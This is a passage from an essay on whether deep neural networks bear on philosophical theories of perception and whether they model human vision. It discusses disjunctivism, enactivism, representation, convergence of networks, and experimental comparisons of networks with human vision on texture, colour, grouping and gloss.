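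## Views on which perceiving is not representing

Deep learning is also called "representation learning", and most of the arguments so far assume that perceivers, like networks, have internal states that stand for things around them. Some philosophers deny that human perception works this way. If they are right, a result about a network's representations does not automatically apply to human seeing.

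### Seeing as a relation to things

Naive realists hold that when someone sees a table, the table is part of the experience as well as a cause of it, so what the experience is like depends partly on what the table is like. When someone hallucinates a table, there is no table to be part of the experience. On this view, hallucinating is therefore a different kind of event from seeing, even if the person can't tell them apart. Philosophers call the claim that the two differ in kind disjunctivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), the name comes from J. M. Hinton's proposal that "I seem to see a flash of light" means only that either I see a flash or I am having the illusion of one.

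M. G. F. Martin's main argument for naive realism comes from introspection. Someone who tries to attend to their experience of an apple ends up attending to the apple. Martin thinks naive realists can accept this at face value whenever people really see apples, while their opponents have to say that experience is never quite what it seems. Many opponents reply that a state representing an apple would also seem to present the apple itself. John Campbell argues instead from people's ability to think of "that cup" as something that exists whether or not anyone is looking. He argues that experience could not explain this ability if it were already a representation of the cup.

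Charles Travis argues that the senses bring people's surroundings into view without representing them as being any particular way. In *Siegel's Contents*, a reply to Susanna Siegel, he uses an example from Frege. People see the sun, but *that the sun has set* is something they recognise when they look, not another thing they see. Siegel thinks experiences can be inaccurate, as when a fish in a bowl looks to be to the right of a castle but is directly above it. Travis replies that a fish above the castle looks exactly like that from the viewer's position. Nothing in the look makes it represent one arrangement rather than the other, he argues, so any mistake lies in what the viewer concludes.

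He also distinguishes two senses of "represent". The bags under a woman's eyes may represent years of living with a snorer, in the sense that the snoring caused them. But they don't represent her life as being a certain way, as a sentence about it would. By this standard, a unit that becomes active whenever a photograph contains a chair represents chairs only in the first sense.

### Burge against McDowell

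Philosophers had already debated whether the science of perception could refute such views. In 2005 Tyler Burge claimed that disjunctivism conflicts with perceptual psychology. Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, illustrates the argument with a traveller in a desert. In one case she sees an oasis through blowing sand. In the other there is only a mirage, but exactly the same light reaches her eyes. Burge's "proximality principle" holds that the same stimulation of the senses, in perceivers with the same psychological make-up, produces the same type of perceptual state unless something malfunctions or interferes. The traveller is therefore in the same type of state in both cases. Burge takes disjunctivists to deny that the two cases share any type of perceptual state that matters for explanation.

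It is hard to deny that the same stimulation can lead to correct or incorrect perceptions. Someone standing still, without landmarks, can't distinguish a chair at fifteen metres from a larger one at twenty. Burge thinks the proximality principle is just as secure, because psychologists explain perception by finding laws for how stimulation leads to perceptual states.

John McDowell replied in 2010 that he had never denied that the two cases have something in common. His disjunctivism is about knowledge. Seeing the oasis puts the traveller in a position to know there is water ahead, and facing the mirage doesn't. He also holds that a theory of the computations inside a perceiver is not a theory of the person's seeing. In *Tyler Burge on disjunctivism (II)* (2013), he adds that computing, in the primary sense, is something people learn to do with understanding, and that visual systems and computers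 do it only in an extended sense.

Burge replied in 2011 that McDowell had seriously misunderstood the science. According to Burge, psychologists also study conscious perceiving by whole individuals and rely on people's reports to do so.

Burge seems right that an experiment on how white a page looks in shadow is about the person looking at it, and not only about a part of that person's brain. But this doesn't refute McDowell. Goldhaber points out that psychologists classify perceptual states by what people report and how they behave, and the traveller would say and do the same things in both cases. Psychologists can therefore treat her two states as alike without implying that they are equally good grounds for belief. Similarly, an explanation of a calculator's electronics need not explain why its answers are correct.

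The science threatens naive realists more because they think the experiences of seeing and hallucinating themselves differ. If a scientist produced in someone's brain exactly the activity that occurs when the person sees an oasis, the person would presumably hallucinate one. Naive realists can say that seeing also requires the oasis. But the brain activity is enough for the hallucination and also occurs during seeing, so whatever experience the hallucination involves should be present during seeing too. It is then unclear what the oasis adds. Martin answers that there is nothing more to the character of such a hallucination than that the person can't tell it from seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers find this untenable, and it does seem odd to describe a vivid experience only by what the person can't tell it from.

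A deep network that classifies photographs fits the proximality principle almost perfectly. Given the same pixels and weights, every layer produces the same numbers, whether the camera was facing an oasis or a mirage. Burge could therefore treat a network as a model of the state that the two cases share, though he wouldn't count every layer as perceiving. In *Reply to Block* (2014), he says that the earliest stages of visual processing only register information and can't be accurate or inaccurate. According to the review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks perception begins with constancy. A network that could identify paper as white in both sun and shade would be a better candidate for perceiving than a layer that detects edges, which would probably not qualify.

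McDowell could accept that the same network models processes inside a perceiver but deny that it models the perceiver's seeing. For a naive realist, the network leaves out the thing seen and models at most what the brain contributes to seeing. That contribution may still be large, and modeling it could explain, for example, why people notice one object and miss another. A more accurate network wouldn't change any of these responses, because the dispute between Burge and McDowell is not about how well the visual system works.

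### Seeing as something a person does

Enactivists drop representations for a different reason. J. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued in 2001 that seeing is a way of exploring the surroundings, guided by practical knowledge of how the input to the eyes changes with movement. A round plate's outline narrows when someone tilts it and grows when they lean closer. On their account, seeing that the plate is round depends on grasping these patterns, and the brain doesn't need a detailed inner picture of the plate because the person can always look again.

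Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, discuss a similar idea from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He thought that once a blind man is used to his cane, he perceives with it, as if its tip could feel. The man no longer has to work out the cane's position from the pressure on his hand, and then the shape of whatever it is touching.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than O'Regan and Noë and hold that basic perceiving has no content at all, meaning that nothing in it is true or false of the world. In their view, brain states vary with what is in front of the eyes without representing it, just as tree rings vary with a tree's age without representing that age. They think content comes later, with language and shared practices.

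The five-pixel rows from the first section can show what a passive classifier leaves out. Imagine a device that sees only one pixel at a time but can move along the row. Each view is either lit or dark, so one view is not enough to distinguish pattern A, which has two adjacent lit pixels, from pattern B, which has a dark pixel between its two lit ones. But the device can start at the left, move right until it reaches a lit pixel, and then take one more step. If that pixel is lit, the pattern is A, and if it is dark, the pattern is B. The device distinguishes the patterns by how its input changes when it moves. The convolutional network received the whole row at once and could not move to get new input.

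In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions based on what it observes, and training adjusts its weights so that it earns more reward. Some of these systems include a world model, which predicts what the system will observe next if it takes a certain action. This comes close to the practical knowledge that O'Regan and Noë describe, so the passivity of image classifiers is not a good reason to reject deep learning in general. A network that only predicts the next frame of a video is an intermediate case. It can learn how plates look as they turn, but it can't learn which changes depend on its own movements, because it never moves anything.

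A system's ability to act does less to answer Hutto and Myin. The device that moves along the row must be in a different state after it reaches a lit pixel, or it wouldn't take just one more step. Someone who believes in representations will say that this state stands for a lit pixel. Hutto and Myin can reply that the state only makes the device do the right thing next. Both descriptions could also fit a much more sophisticated robot, so its success wouldn't settle which is right.

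### Keeping the networks and dropping the representations

Beckmann and colleagues think deep networks favour the critics of representation. They propose a method called computational phenomenology, which draws on phenomenology, the careful description of experience from the first-person point of view. They follow Husserl, whose work Lopes used against the same networks, in setting aside the question of whether a world exists beyond experience. A researcher picks out one process in lived experience and compares it with the way a network performs a similar task.

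One of their examples is an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer in which a person looks at a room for a few minutes through a mirror that tilts it by 45 degrees. At first the room looks slanted, but then it suddenly looks upright. Merleau-Ponty thought this happens because the person begins to feel at home in the room they see, as if they could open its cupboard or sit at its table. He also thought that objects, especially faces, show people which way is up. Beckmann and colleagues compare this with RotNet, a network that learns to detect whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Maps of its activity show that it relies heavily on faces and other objects in the picture.

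On their account, neither the person nor RotNet uses an inner symbol for "up". Past experience has formed habits that shape how the room looks. They compare this to the way training gradually adjusts a network's weights without storing each picture separately. They also deny that the lists of numbers engineers extract from a network's layers are representations for the network. The fact that engineers use these numbers to stand for pictures doesn't show that the network uses them that way.

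The comparison with RotNet suggests a useful experiment to test whether the tilted room takes longer to look upright when the faces are removed. But Merleau-Ponty's explanation depends on what the person could do in the room, and RotNet can't do anything in it. Beckmann and colleagues themselves note another difference, that people's perception unfolds over time in a way that a network's processing of a single picture does not.

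They also argue mainly against symbols like those of a classical computer program, each of which stands for one thing and follows explicit rules, rather than against representation in general. Few people who attribute representations to deep networks have such symbols in mind. Buckner's regions in a similarity space, for example, are spread over many units and have no grammar. A habit could also involve representations. If RotNet's later layers use the activity caused by an upside-down face to determine the picture's orientation, the network is using information carried by that activity, whether or not anyone can break the process down into symbols.

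### The case for representations

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that no creature or machine could behave intelligently without representations. He begins with a photograph of his cat, which has about 1.5 million pixels, each of which can be any of 256 shades of grey. There are 256<sup>1,542,984</sup> possible images of this size, so a system that had to learn the right response to each one separately would never finish.

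Tens of millions of weights are enough for a network to recognise objects, and by 2019 one tool classified a photograph as showing a cat with 99.5% confidence. Poldrack argues that such networks succeed because the assumptions built into them match the structure of the world, in which large things are made of smaller ones. He adds that networks that recognise objects well also predict activity in the visual areas of monkeys' brains.

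He then argues that the states inside these systems do what representations are supposed to do. A representation must be able to operate when the thing it represents is absent. When researchers stimulated selected cells in a mouse's visual cortex, the mouse behaved as though it had seen something that wasn't there. A representation must also be able to be wrong. If someone changes a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, a network may classify it as a gibbon, which looks like a mistake.

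It isn't obvious what makes a representation mistaken. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a state in someone's brain usually occurs when they see a dog, but a horse in poor light also causes it. We could say that the state represents dogs and misrepresented the horse, or that it represents either dogs or badly lit horses and was accurate. Knowing that both animals cause the state can't settle which description is correct.

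Poldrack answers that we know exactly what a network was trained to do. It was trained to make fewer errors in classifying objects, so calling a panda a gibbon is an error. Many philosophers take a similar approach to animals. Ruth Millikan holds that a state represents what evolution selected it to respond to, and Nicholas Shea allows that learning can play the same role.

This is a reasonable answer to Fodor, though it doesn't determine content very precisely. A network would have scored the same in training whether its state stood for gibbons, photographs of gibbons, or a texture that only gibbons had in the training pictures. How the rest of the system uses the state could narrow this down, as Landau and Keren suggest, but a classifier does little after producing a label.

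The argument about the number of possible images also doesn't establish representation. It shows only that a successful system must have a structure that suits the world, and a key has a structure that suits its lock without representing the lock. The shared filter in a convolutional network builds in the assumption that anything can appear anywhere, yet no state of the network needs to represent this assumption. Poldrack needs his further points about error and absence to show that a system whose structure suits the world also represents it.

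If Poldrack is right about subpersonal representations, Hutto and Myin have a problem, as do Beckmann and colleagues. McDowell doesn't, because his claim is about what a person does. Travis could also accept subpersonal representations while denying that a person's experience of the cat represents anything.

### Whether networks converge on the same world

If separate networks ended up with the same categories, the structure of the world might explain why. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues trained a large network on unlabelled stills from ten million YouTube videos. One of its units came to respond mainly to human faces and another to cats. But people chose what to film, so these categories may partly reflect human interests.

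Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that an ideal reality lies behind what people sense. To compare two networks, they gave both the same pictures and listed, for each picture, the others that each network placed nearest to it. They then measured the average overlap between the two networks' lists. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than the weaker ones.

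They also compared vision networks with language models by giving the vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its map of the captions matched the vision networks' maps of the pictures.

Part of their explanation is that fewer internal arrangements can handle many tasks than can handle one. They also prove a result about an idealised world in which each event has exactly one picture and one description, with nothing lost in either. They consider networks that learn to tell things that occur close together from things paired at random. Under certain conditions, such a network arranges items so that the similarity of a and b equals, up to a constant,

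log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

Here P(a) is how often a occurs, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If forks appear in 1% of scenes but in 40% of scenes with a knife, the ratio is 40, and forks and knives end up close together on the map. In the idealised world the ratio is the same for pictures of forks and knives as for the words, so both networks arrive at the same map. In a test with real data, maps built from how often colours occurred together, in photographs or in text, roughly resembled the human one.

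The real world doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between the two kinds of network, as their account predicts. Even so, the highest agreement they report between vision and language was 0.16 out of 1. If each list had ten items, this would mean fewer than two in common. They leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

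Later work has weakened the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić 2026) shows that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some measures of similarity rise with the number of units in a layer even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper networks will tend to be better.

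To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that, for example, pictures no longer went with their own captions. Any similarity that remained had to be due to chance, so they counted only scores clearly above that level. The growing agreement in the overall shape of the maps then largely disappeared. The maps still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. This is a real result, since unrelated networks that each listed an item's ten nearest neighbours out of a thousand would share only about 1% of them, but it falls well short of a common map of reality.

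Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. Networks trained on pictures from the internet are all influenced by the habits of the people who took the pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for humanlike systems and the available hardware could also make networks converge.

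If the structure of the world does explain the agreement, that would support the view that some categories exist to be discovered, which naive realists already accept. If tables and trees are part of what people experience, it is unsurprising that different systems sort them in similar ways. Convergence would therefore be evidence for realism about the world's structure, which is a different claim from realism about representations. Two rivers in the same valley follow similar courses because of the valley's shape, without representing it.

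Deep learning bears slightly more on enactivism. Some enactivists, such as Francisco Varela, hold that the world an organism perceives depends on its body and what it can do. If systems with very different bodies converged on the same categories, this would count against the view. But present networks mostly learn from photographs that people took, at human height and in light that humans can see. A fairer test would compare systems that gathered their own data by moving in different ways. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines convergence in networks that predict the results of actions, and describes the question as largely unexplored.

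Beckmann and colleagues can accept that networks converge without giving up their method. Huh and colleagues' mathematics allows an "event" to be just a label that ties observations together, with no physical meaning, and they suggest that this may be closer to what Plato intended. On that reading, networks converge on patterns among observations, and what lies beyond the observations remains an open question.

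Evidence about how networks use their states would do more to settle the dispute over representation. If researchers altered a robot's "gibbon" state while it looked at a panda, and the robot then searched the trees for the animal, it would be hard to maintain that the state was only a by-product of what the camera received. Hutto and Myin would have to explain the robot's behaviour without saying it had mistaken the panda for a gibbon. Travis could allow that the robot had made a mistake and still deny that a person's seeing a panda involves representing it as anything.

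## Whether networks that recognise objects explain human vision

Buckner's account of abstraction applies to people only if human vision works enough like a deep network. Childers and colleagues doubted that it does, because a network can sort pictures by features too faint for people to see. Vision scientists have checked the resemblance by using networks to predict brain activity and by testing them in the kinds of experiment psychologists run on people. Networks have mostly done well on the predictions and badly on the experiments, and researchers disagree about which matters more.

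### Predicting a brain from a network

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues published the result that started this research. They had recordings from nerve cells in monkeys that looked at pictures of eight kinds of object, shown at various angles on unrelated backgrounds, so a table might float above a landscape. The researchers put the same pictures through a deep convolutional network and tried to predict each cell's firing from the activity of the network's units.

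To make such a prediction, researchers give every unit in one layer a weight and add up the weighted activities. They choose the weights whose sum best matches the cell's firing on some of the pictures, then test the same weights on pictures they have set aside. They need the separate pictures because a layer has so many units that some weighted sum would fit the first set by luck.

A common score is the share of the variation in firing that the prediction accounts for. Suppose a cell fires 10, 20 and 30 times a second for three pictures that the researchers set aside, and the network predicts 14, 20 and 26. The squared errors add up to 16 + 0 + 16 = 32. The squared differences between the actual rates and their average of 20 add up to 200. The prediction misses 32/200, or 16%, of the variation and accounts for the other 84%. Even a perfect model would score below 100%, because a cell's response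 to the same picture varies each time it is shown.

Lindsay reports that Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects better also better predicted the responses of cells in the monkey's visual cortex. The last layer gave the best predictions for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing, and the layer before it did best for V4, an earlier stage. A network trained only to classify objects even predicted the cells' responses better than one trained directly to predict them. It therefore seemed that the demands of recognising objects had led the network and the monkey to similar solutions.

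Lindsay also describes later work in which researchers used networks to design pictures that would make a chosen cell fire as strongly as possible. The pictures looked unnatural and were unlike the photographs in the training set, yet they made the cells fire above their normal rates. This is better evidence than another good score on ordinary photographs, because the researchers had to get the cell to do something new.

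For some years it was reasonable to hope that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by building better classifiers. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, present evidence that this has stopped working. They examined Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and the choices people and monkeys make. Predictions of activity in inferior temporal cortex (IT) improved as accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, at which point the best networks explained roughly half the variation in that activity. More accurate networks have tended to predict it less well.

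Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks on a different set of monkey recordings. Of these networks, 111 matched human accuracy on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, and four beat it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, modelled the monkeys' cells no better than MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019.

Their explanation is that the most accurate networks have learned to use features that people don't. In an online game called ClickMe, players taught a virtual student to recognise objects by marking the most informative parts of a picture. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A network trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input matched the players best, accounting for about half the variation in their marks. More accurate networks matched people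 less well, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. Players may not know exactly what their visual systems rely on, but they agreed closely with one another, and the parts they marked did help people to recognise the objects.

When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of the picture as the players, the networks became significantly better at predicting activity in IT. So deep networks can become more like brains, but they needed data from people to do it. Networks no longer become more like brains just by getting better at recognising objects, so the inference from "this network sees as well as we do" to "it probably sees as we do" has lost much of its support.

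### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

A digital clock has no gears, but it can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, borrow this example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin to argue that a network's success at predicting brain activity is weak evidence that it works like a brain. Their article led to a long debate, which the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in 2023.

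They support the point with an experiment by Marin Dujmović and colleagues, who added a small patch of pixels to each photograph in a set. The position of the patch depended on what the photograph showed, so a network could learn to classify the photographs from the patch alone. Dujmović and colleagues then compared the network's similarity map with the one in monkeys' IT, and found that they could raise or lower the match by moving the patches. When categories that were close together in the monkeys' map also had patches close together, the network matched the monkeys as closely as networks trained on ImageNet and the unaltered photographs did.

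The experimenters had to arrange the patches to get this result, so ordinary networks may not get their scores this way. But a high score doesn't rule out that they do, and ordinary photographs contain similar coincidences. Elephants share both a shape and a kind of skin, so a network that responds to skin could predict the responses of a cell that responds to shape.

The scores also rested on little data. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, Brain-Score's ratings for IT came from five studies with a total of three monkeys. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of V1 recordings, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another, with 0.245. Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam scanned people using a more powerful design than earlier studies and did not find the neat correspondence between later network layers and later brain areas. Even untrained networks, which can't identify anything,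 often predict brain activity fairly well.

Bowers and colleagues prefer to judge models by controlled experiments, in which researchers change one thing about a picture and see what difference it makes. They review more than a dozen findings about human vision that networks fail to reproduce. For example, people can tell whether the upper of two short vertical lines is shifted left or right. They find this harder if a square surrounds the lines, but adding more squares alongside makes it easier again, apparently because the squares form a group of their own. Standard networks don't benefit from the extra squares.

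People also recognise objects by how their parts fit together. In one experiment, they learned to recognise figures made of a few lines. When the experimenters moved one line from above its neighbour to below it, people rarely mistook the new figure for the original, but they often missed bigger changes that kept every line on the same side of its neighbours. Networks mistook both kinds of altered figure for the original, even after training on how lines were positioned relative to each other. When people judged which unfamiliar three-dimensional shapes looked most alike, the best network matched their judgements 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that inferred the shapes' structure matched them 87% of the time.

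Networks can also do things that people can't. In one study, networks learned to sort about a million images of random static into a thousand arbitrary categories. They may be using the same capacity to memorise when they classify photographs, even though their answers there look sensible.

### What the critics said

Many commentators granted these failures but objected to the conclusion. DiCarlo and colleagues, some of whom built Brain-Score, complained that Bowers and colleagues had named no better model. Golan and colleagues argued that networks deserve to be called the best models because they explain how anyone could make sense of complex natural scenes at all. Spratling argued that a model that can't process images isn't worth evaluating. Love and Mok mocked a return to "toy models" of "toy problems".

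In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply that they never proposed abandoning deep networks, and that a model's ability to identify photographs is "a perk, not a barrier to entry". They point to JIM, a neural network from 1992 that recognises simple line drawings from their parts and how the parts are arranged. JIM accounts for people's sensitivity to this arrangement, though it cannot process photographs.

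Neither sort of model is clearly the best. A model of how people find a chair in a snapshot has to find the chair, which JIM can't do, and has to find it roughly as people do, which the networks often don't. Bowers and colleagues are right that a benchmark score can't show that a model meets the second requirement. They go too far in saying that networks account for almost nothing in psychology, since they concede some successes in their own reply. For instance, networks trained on ImageNet are sensitive to many of the shape features that the psychologist Irving Biederman thought people use to recognise objects. This surprised Bowers and colleagues, who repeated the test and got the same result.

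Love and Mok cited a more direct test of similarity, in which Sexton and Love replaced the activity in one layer of a network with translated brain activity from a subject looking at the same picture. The rest of the network then identified the picture more often than chance. Bowers and colleagues reply that accuracy fell from about 80% to below 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to below 2% in another. They add that the translation might have turned information about shape into information about texture. Noisy recordings could explain part of the fall, but the remaining accuracy is weak evidence that the network and the brain represent things alike.

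Michael Tarr was less concerned, because he thought hardly anyone really believes that networks are models of the human visual system. He compared people who take such claims at face value to a man who buys a pig because a brochure suggested pigs could fly. But Golan and DiCarlo, with their colleagues, make the claim in earnest in the same exchange, and philosophers who want to know what deep learning has found out about perception are among those who read such claims.

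### Texture and shape

The most famous difference between networks and people concerns texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos 2023), the team tried to make the comparison fair by showing people each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, so that they had to rely on a first impression. People nearly always went by shape. Among the networks' answers that fitted either the shape or the texture, between 57.1% and 82.8% fitted the texture, depending on the network. One network classified the cat as an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" wasn't among its top three guesses.

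Networks can use shape, but the shapes they use tend to be small and local. Nicholas Baker and colleagues tested networks on plain black silhouettes, and the networks classified some correctly. When the researchers roughened the outline of a silhouette, such as a camel's, the networks did much worse, though people could still recognise the animal. When they cut the silhouette up and rearranged the pieces, people struggled and the networks did better.

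Training a network to rely on shape does not ensure that it will keep doing so. Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues first trained networks on pictures in which only shape was a reliable guide, then taught them new categories that they could learn either from shape or from another cue, such as the colour of one segment. People learned the new categories by shape, but the networks switched to the other cue, even when the researchers had frozen 49 of a network's 50 layers after the first stage of training.

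These results describe older networks, and some of the gap has since closed. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks. One of them, CLIP, relied on shape more than older networks did, but still much less than people do. Networks trained on at least 14 million images were nearly as accurate as people on distorted pictures, which earlier networks had failed to recognise, and two were more accurate overall.

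The networks still made different mistakes from people. Suppose two people each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 and both to be wrong on 4, so they would match on 68. If they actually match on 84, which is halfway between 68 and 100, their error consistency is 0.5. Error consistency between people and even the best of the 52 networks was only about half as high as between one person and another.

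Newer evidence is mixed. Wichmann and Geirhos report that recent networks rely more and more on shape, and in the 2023 debate Wichmann and his colleagues mentioned a transformer trained on four billion images whose choices came much closer to people's. But Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks were moving away from the features people use. Both findings could be true, since a network may classify an image by a cat's outline rather than an elephant's skin when the two conflict, and still take much of its evidence from the background when they don't. The claim that deep networks see texture where people see shape was a fair summary of networks trained on ImageNet in 2019, but it is out of date as a claim about deep networks in general.

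### Colour

In *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) showed 100 people two blocks, each made of two colours, and asked which block's colours were more alike. They then checked whether various models chose the same block as most people. These included a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained to classify photographs, and a network trained to copy the style of paintings. The researchers' own model used wavelets, a fixed set of simple filters similar to those in the early visual system, and was not trained.

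| Model | Agreement with most people, all 200 comparisons | The 104 less selective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 46.5% | 53.8% |
| Convolutional network | 56.5% | 71.1% |
| Style network | 66% | 75.0% |
| Wavelet model | 71% | 76.9% |

Guessing would give 50%. The first column makes the convolutional network look worse than it is, because Nadler and colleagues mainly chose colours on which it strongly disagreed with the wavelet model. When two models pick different blocks, at least one must be wrong, and here it was usually the network. The second column covers comparisons that included at least one pair of colours on which the two models roughly agreed. In these comparisons, the convolutional network scores within six percentage points of the wavelet model, while the vision transformer remains close to chance.

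This is less damaging than it sounds. Cars come in every colour, so training a network only to name them favours discarding colour, and GPT-4, which was never trained on that task, matched people's colour ratings closely. But human vision recognises cars and keeps their colour too, so a network trained only to name things may be a poor guide to the parts of vision that naming doesn't need. All three networks use designs from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones trained on other tasks might do better.

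A 2022 study by J. P. de Vries and colleagues was more favourable. People find two shades easier to tell apart if one counts as green and the other as blue than if both count as green. De Vries and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise objects also came to sort colours into categories, and that one trained to classify scenes did not. They concluded that colour categories arise from learning to recognise objects. Bowers and colleagues noticed that, according to an appendix, an untrained network also had such categories to some degree. Training on objects may still sharpen the categories, but it can't be their only source.

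### Grouping and an illusion

Gestalt psychologists noticed a century ago that people see patterns as well as their elements. Two dots close together look like a pair, and three in a row look like a line. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 16 networks for this with a method from research on people. They start with two pictures that differ only in the position of a single dot, then add a second dot at the same place in both. The second dot doesn't distinguish the pictures by itself, but it may lie near the first dot in one picture and far from it in the other. People then tell the pictures apart more quickly, because they see the spacing as well as the dots.

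The researchers measured how far apart each network's responses to the two pictures were, before and after adding the dot. In the final layer, all the convolutional networks trained with labels responded to spacing and to whether dots lay in a line, and half of them responded to the angle between dots. The effects also ranked in the same order of size as in people. Bowers and colleagues had listed an earlier version of this study as a plain failure, so their list slightly overstated the networks' failures.

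Before the final layer, however, the extra dot usually made no difference or made the two pictures harder to tell apart. Most psychologists think people group the parts of a scene before they recognise what is in it, so the networks seem to do the two in the wrong order. The networks also did less well with more complex figures. Of the five sets of figures that helped people most, only three helped the networks at all consistently. Networks that had learned without labels mostly showed the opposite of the human effect. These included two from the DINO family, which are otherwise attractive as models of learning from experience.

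A network also responds oddly to the scintillating grid, an illusion in which people see black spots flicker inside white dots where grey lines cross. Sun and Dekel (2019), in *ImageNet-Trained Deep Neural Network Exhibits Illusion-Like Response to the Scintillating Grid*, gave a convolutional network called VGG-19 a series of grids whose dots ranged from black, at 0, to white, at 1. For each grid, they measured how much the network's output differed from its output for black dots. When they removed the lines, which also destroys the illusion for people, the difference kept growing as the dots got whiter, as one would expect. With the lines in place, it grew until the dots reached 0.55 and then shrank, so the output for white dots was closer to the output for black dots than the output for dots at 0.55 was. In an earlier experiment, eight people began to see the illusion at about 0.60.

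The agreement is impressive, but there are reasons for caution. The lines had a whiteness of 0.5, so the turning point came just after the dots became lighter than the lines, and the network may have been reacting to that change. Sun and Dekel found a much weaker effect in ResNet, a more accurate network. The effect also arose in VGG-19's late layers, whereas most theories place the cause of the illusion in the eye or in the first stages of the visual cortex.

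### Gloss

The most interesting result for philosophers may be about gloss. How glossy a surface looks depends on the highlights in the image, which depend on the material, the lighting and the shape of the object. People can still judge gloss, but they make systematic mistakes. For example, the same varnish can look shinier on a bumpy surface than on a smooth one.

In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) trained networks on computer-generated pictures of such surfaces. The networks learned to model the pictures without labels for material or lighting, yet they came to group the pictures by both. Their successes and errors in judging gloss also matched people's. Networks trained with labels to judge gloss did not make the human mistakes. Bowers and colleagues accept this as a good result from a controlled study,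 though they regard it as an exception.

For *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (2026), Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues collected gloss ratings for thousands of computer-generated objects. People agreed with one another, but their ratings differed systematically from the surfaces' actual reflectance. The researchers then trained some networks to estimate the actual reflectance and others to reproduce the human ratings. Estimating reflectance required a deep network, while tiny networks were enough to reproduce the ratings.

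These networks learned from human gloss ratings, so they could be expected to match them, but it is surprising that such tiny networks were enough. People may therefore judge gloss by a fairly simple shortcut that works most of the time.

### What would count as an explanation

If prediction is enough for explanation, both networks explain human gloss perception. Storrs and colleagues' prediction is more impressive because their networks reproduced human mistakes without receiving any human ratings. But the two networks are very different, so at most one of them can be doing in detail what the visual system does. Wichmann and Geirhos call a model statistical if it only maps the right inputs to the right outputs, and mechanistic if its parts also correspond to causes. They think deep networks are so far at best statistical models of human vision.

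We could instead require the network and the person to share a mechanism. Bowers and colleagues have this standard in mind, but whether two things share a mechanism depends on the level at which we describe them. The quartz clock and the geared clock in their example have no parts in common, yet each keeps time by counting the beats of something that swings or vibrates regularly. At that level they work alike, and someone who learned how the quartz clock works would also learn something true about the geared one.

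For gloss, one level of explanation is how the visual system acquires its sense of shininess. Storrs and colleagues suggest that brains learn it by picking up regularities in the images they receive. The failure of training with labels supports this idea, which is plausible anyway because babies aren't told how reflective objects are. But if a very simple computation is enough to produce the human pattern of mistakes, evolution might have built it in, or some other kind of learning might have produced it. Another level is what the visual system does with a particular image once it has this sense. Morimoto and colleagues have the better candidate here, because a few simple steps are easier to look for in a brain, though neither result identifies the cells involved. The two proposals would fit together if learning without labels tends to produce the simple computation. Researchers could test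 this by looking for the tiny network's computation inside the larger one.

The least demanding standard is proof that something is possible, and the gloss networks meet it easily. Storrs and colleagues built a system that learned about gloss from images without already knowing any optics, which someone might have argued was impossible because images are too ambiguous. Wichmann and Geirhos value deep networks most for demonstrations of this kind, and point out that images have proved to contain much more usable information than some vision scientists supposed. Such a proof refutes the claim that a task can't be done, but because the network need not resemble the brain at all, it leaves open whether people do the task the same way.

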